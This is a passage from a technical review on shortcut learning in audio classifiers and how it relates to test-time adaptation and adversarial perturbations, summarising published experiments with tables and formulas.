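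Worst-group training is designed for the case where the domain does predict the label. It divides the training data into groups by both label and suspected shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) describes the usual objective, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

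where $n_g$ is the number of recordings in group $g$ and $\ell_\theta$ the loss on one of them.

The clinic has four groups, one for each combination of diagnosis and room. A detector that follows the hum misclassifies only 5% of people overall, but that includes every patient in the quiet room and every healthy person in the humming room. A detector that follows the voice misclassifies 20% of each group. Ordinary training favors the hum detector, while worst-group training favors the voice detector.

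This method seems to have no published audio results, and the evidence from images comes with caveats. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the method needs group labels for every training and validation example, and that a low training loss in the small groups does not guarantee good results on new data. The clinic could label the groups only if somebody had already noticed the hum. With 1,000 recordings, it would have only 25 in each of the two difficult groups, so a large network could memorise those 50 and still use the hum for the rest.

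### Adapting to noise after training

Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished classifier to the unlabelled recordings it meets in use. Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, took three methods from image classification and applied them to networks that recognise spoken words:

- TENT recomputes the means and standard deviations that the network uses to normalise its internal values, then adjusts the normalisation to make the predictions more confident.
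- TTT continues training on a self-supervised task, here deciding whether somebody has shifted a clip to the left, to the right or not at all.
- CoNMix retrains the whole network over many passes through the test set, rewarding confident, varied predictions that agree across altered versions of a clip.

The table gives error rates before and after adaptation, with the noise of someone washing dishes at 10 dB. Each method uses a different network, so the error rates before adaptation also differ.

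| Method | AudioMNIST, spoken digits | Speech Commands, official split | Speech Commands, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 67.9% → 17.2% | 33.1% → 77.3% | 26.7% → 18.3% |
| TTT | 66.5% → 53.9% | 7.8% → 9.2% | 8.9% → 9.4% |
| CoNMix, modified | 41.4% → 6.4% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.8% → 9.4% |

TENT removed three quarters of the errors on one collection and more than doubled them on another. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences in distribution between training and test data. The order of the clips might be a more specific cause. TENT computes its statistics from small batches, and if the official test set is sorted by word, a batch may contain only one or two words. The averages would then reflect those words as well as the noise, and normalising would remove some of the information that identifies them. The collection where TENT helped used a random split, which would mix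 the words. The paper does not report the order, so this is a guess.

TTT, the method closest to self-supervised pretraining, made little difference on Speech Commands. CoNMix improved every result shown, but it needs the whole test set in advance. Its figures are also probably optimistic, because the researchers changed its loss separately for each dataset after the original version raised some error rates.

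None of these methods is likely to remove a shortcut. Making a detector more confident on recordings from a new clinic would strengthen whatever rule it already follows, including a shortcut.

### How much comes from the objective

The keyword experiment allows a rough comparison because Mørk and colleagues varied pretraining and noise separately. The next table shows accuracy averaged over clean speech and seven levels of unfamiliar noise.

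| | Clean labelled clips | Half of the labelled clips noisy |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 53.2% | 59.2% |
| Pretraining on clean speech | 60.1% | 67.6% |

Pretraining added 6.9 points when the labelled clips were clean and 8.4 when they were noisy. Using noisy labelled clips instead of clean ones added 6.0 points without pretraining and 7.5 with it. The two benefits are similar in size, and neither replaces the other. Predicting clean targets from noisy speech added another 1.2 points. The extra recordings may explain part of the gain from pretraining, but Zhu and colleagues also found a large gain, apparently without any extra speech, so the pretraining objective also contributes.

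The ocean study kept the objective fixed, and changing only the audio raised accuracy from 43.1% to 72.0%. For microphones, the evidence favours varied data even more clearly, although few experiments have changed only the objective. Training on simulated devices helped with other simulated devices, and training on babble helped with everyday noise. But an encoder pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of speech failed on a codec unlike anything in the fine-tuning audio.

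## Do adversarial perturbations exploit the same weakness?

Café noise and codecs damage a recording in the same way whichever classifier receives it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody computes for a particular model, choosing it to raise that model's loss. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, write the search for the perturbation $\delta$ as

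$$\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $x$ its input, $y$ the correct label and $S$ the set of permitted changes. $S$ can limit the change to any single value, so that $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, or the total power. At an SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the power of the recording.

If shortcuts make a model easier to fool with adversarial perturbations, removing them should make it harder to fool. However, a successful attack does not reveal which cue the model was using, because the search for a perturbation can change any property of the recording, whereas the interventions used to diagnose shortcuts change one named property.

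### Many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the $n$ samples in a clip by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the most effective change raises every sample with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every sample with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The score then moves by

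$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. One second of audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 samples. With a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of at most 0.001 per sample, the score can move by 1.6. If the score is in log-odds, a move from 0.8 to −0.8 takes the probability of a label from 69% to 31%.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each sample goes up or down by 0.001 at random and every weight has a size of 0.1, the typical effect on the score is $0.001 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{16{,}000}$, or about 0.013. The chosen perturbation has 126 times the effect.

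This is also why training with random noise gives little protection. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89% of perturbed images of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced this to 86%. Adversarial training, which perturbs the training examples against the current model and keeps their correct labels, reduced it to 18% in a larger version of the network.

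### Predictive features that people cannot perceive

The best-known argument for a link with shortcuts comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label $y = \pm 1$, and as robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

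A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but becomes unreliable under small adversarial perturbations. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so a network learns both. A perturbation that a person doesn't notice can then reverse the non-robust features.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, all images from a class received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently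 pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the real classes. These patterns resemble shortcuts because people would not use them, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment does not show that the patterns stop working on images from other sources. They may be part of the task cue. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, and not to artefacts of the dataset.

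A shortcut can also be robust to small perturbations. If the hum in the clinic's recordings has an amplitude of 0.02, a change of 0.001 per sample can't remove it. A detector that relied entirely on the hum could be hard to fool with such changes and still fail on recordings from another hospital.

### Fooling a model that has no shortcut

The linear calculation does not depend on where the weights came from, so it also applies to a classifier that has learned only the task cue. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, a task with no background to exploit. Perturbing the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but the changes were easy to see because each pixel could shift by up to a quarter of its full range. They concluded that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

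A large number of inputs isn't enough by itself. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small perturbations work if the ordinary score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. Suppose the 16,000 weights form a template of a bird's call, and a clip contains the call at an amplitude of 0.05, matching the template in sign at every sample. The score is $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 16{,}000 = 80$, so a shift of 1.6 would not change the classification. The danger is greater when a classifier must separate two similar calls, because the scores of ordinary clips then lie closer to the boundary.

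Deep networks also depart from the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without using predictive features.

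### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, measured adversarial vulnerability and shortcut reliance in the same image classifiers. They tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks and found that these networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinarily trained ones did. If reliance on backgrounds were the source of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced both.

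Their analysis of linear models explains how this can happen. When an attacker can change the input by a total length of at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in the model's output is

$$\epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \theta_i^2}$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights. Imagine a task cue and a spurious cue that always have the same value in training. Putting a weight of 1 on the task cue gives a length of 1, while putting 0.5 on each gives 0.71. Sharing the weight makes the same predictions in training and cuts the attacker's effect by 29%, so adversarial training favours using the spurious cue as well.

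If the limit applies to each value separately, sharing the weight brings no such benefit. The model then comes to rely on the spurious cue only if that cue has a larger scale than the task cue, as the large input did in Puli and colleagues' artificial data. By analogy, adversarial training might push the clinic's detector away from a faint roughness in the voice and towards a loud hum.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that a stronger spurious correlation could improve accuracy under attack, provided the correlation held in the test data. At least in images, then, a classifier's reliance on shortcuts can increase while its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations decreases. The two weaknesses may still be partly linked. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) hypothesizes that accidental patterns in a few training examples cause some adversarial examples.

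### Attacks on audio classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) attacked five supervised networks that sort sounds into 41 classes, using 246 clips and full access to each network. White noise at 20 dB SNR changed 21% of the predicted labels. At the same SNR, a single step in the direction that would be most effective under the linear account changed 31%. Two multi-step methods changed over 99% at average SNRs of about 42 and 46 dB, with less than a hundredth of the white noise's power. If the networks had been nearly linear, the single large step should have worked almost every time.

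At most 10% of the perturbations made for one network also fooled another, although all five networks were trained on the same dataset. If they all relied on the same shortcut, we would expect more of the perturbations to transfer. But the two attack methods search for changes only just large enough to fool the network under attack, so these changes might not fool a second network even if both used the same cue. The researchers also found no acoustic pattern in the wrong labels, and similar instruments were no easier to confuse than dissimilar ones.

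Self-supervised encoders are vulnerable too. In *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) perturbed clips to change a frozen encoder's output as much as possible, without using the classifier head or the labels. The table gives accuracy on two classification tasks. All scores were 100% before the perturbations, presumably because the researchers chose clips that the systems already classified correctly.

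| Task | Encoder | Random noise, same level | Perturbation made for the other encoder | Perturbation made for this encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | wav2vec 2.0 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 65.7% |
| Keywords | HuBERT | 99.7% | 96.7% | 64.3% |
| Emotions | wav2vec 2.0 | 95.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Emotions | HuBERT | 99.0% | 91.0% | 78.3% |

Robustness to random noise was thus a poor guide to adversarial robustness. An attacker who also knows the classification head can reduce accuracy much further. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) attacked large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM at 30 dB SNR. They counted a clip as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks. Keyword accuracy fell from 94–96% to 5.5–7.5%.

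They then tried to repair the encoder and the head separately. A classifier's answer cannot change if

$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x)\rVert < m(x)$$

where $z$ is the embedding and $m(x)$ its distance from the nearest boundary between classes. The first repair trained the encoder on unlabelled speech to keep its layers stable under perturbation, while staying close to its original output on clean speech. The second moved the head's boundaries further from the clean training examples. The table shows results for wav2vec 2.0.

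| Version | Keywords, clean | Keywords, attacked | Emotions, clean | Emotions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 95.2% | 5.5% | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| Final layer stabilised | 92.5% | 38.2% | 64.8% | 9.8% |
| All layers stabilised | 93.7% | 62.2% | 65.2% | 26.5% |
| All layers stabilised, wider margins in the head | 92.3% | 67.4% | 64.0% | 29.6% |
| Adversarial training of the whole network for each task | 91.0% | 82.9% | 62.6% | 38.7% |

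Most of the improvement came from the encoder, though the head was modified second, when less remained to fix. For the silence shortcut in fake speech, by contrast, trimming the clips used to train the head removed most of the dependence on silence while the encoder stayed frozen. Mousavi and colleagues also left each task's labelled data unchanged, so a model can evidently become much harder to fool even if any spurious correlations in its data remain.

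Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mousavi and colleagues included a supervised encoder for comparison. The attacks and tasks differ too much between papers to rank the two kinds of training, but neither kind offers reliable protection by itself.

### Speech recognition: attacks that transfer

The most direct comparison of self-supervised and supervised models is in speech recognition, where the output is a sentence rather than a class. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) perturbed 85 recordings so that two self-supervised recognisers would transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice. They then tested the perturbed recordings, at about 30 dB SNR, on twelve other recognisers.

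| Recognisers | Chosen words transcribed | Error rate against the true words |
|---|---|---|
| Six self-supervised, pretrained on the same or similar audiobooks | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two self-supervised, pretrained partly or wholly on other speech | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The models in the table differ in other ways, so the researchers also trained wav2vec 2.0 networks without pretraining. Perturbations made for pretrained networks mostly failed on these. The unpretrained networks' lower accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason, since a pretrained network with a similar word error rate, about 11%, was still vulnerable to perturbations made for other pretrained networks.

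When the researchers attacked the unpretrained networks directly, the attacks succeeded almost completely, so the networks were vulnerable even without self-supervision. Self-supervision made an attack on one recogniser much more likely to work on another. Olivier and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden audio requires a network to learn as many features as possible, so separately trained networks end up with more features in common. Supporters of self-supervision count learning so many features as an advantage. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the shared features could just as well be genuine speech cues as shortcuts.

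Their result does not extend to every audio system. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that combine sound, video and text, and found that perturbations made for one audio encoder transferred poorly to others. Wu and colleagues also found that perturbations had much weaker effects when moved between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but they did not optimise the perturbations against several models at once.

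In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that image perturbations transferred well between supervised networks but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Self-supervised encoders trained on images containing only a supervised network's non-robust features learned little that was useful for classification. They call such features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help only one kind of training, which differs from a cue that works in only one dataset. Non-robust features taken from self-supervised models did not transfer either, and self-supervised encoders were still easy to fool, so each kind of training seems to have its own brittle features.

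### The missing experiment in audio

Heinrich and colleagues come closest to measuring both problems in the same audio models. They trained two supervised bird classifiers on focal recordings and tested them on BirdSet's soundscapes. Adversarial training raised mean average precision on unperturbed soundscapes from 0.38 to 0.41 for a network with a linear head, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one with a prototype head. It also made both networks more robust to attacks. Under one moderate attack on the embeddings, the prototype network's robustness score, where 1 means no loss of performance, rose from 0.02 to 0.56. Attacks of the same strength aimed at the labels still defeated every version of both networks.

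This looks like the opposite of what Moayeri and colleagues found, but the tests differ. BirdSet changes the microphones, distances and backgrounds, and nobody measured whether the classifiers had used any of these as a shortcut. The training method perturbed the network's weights as well as its input, so the better soundscape scores may not come from resistance to perturbed sound.

No study appears to have measured both shortcut reliance and adversarial robustness in the same audio models. The two WavLM classifiers for fake speech, one trained with silence and one without, would be a good place to start. If shortcuts make a model easier to fool, smaller perturbations should be enough to fool the classifier trained with silence than the one trained without it, and those perturbations should be concentrated in the silence.
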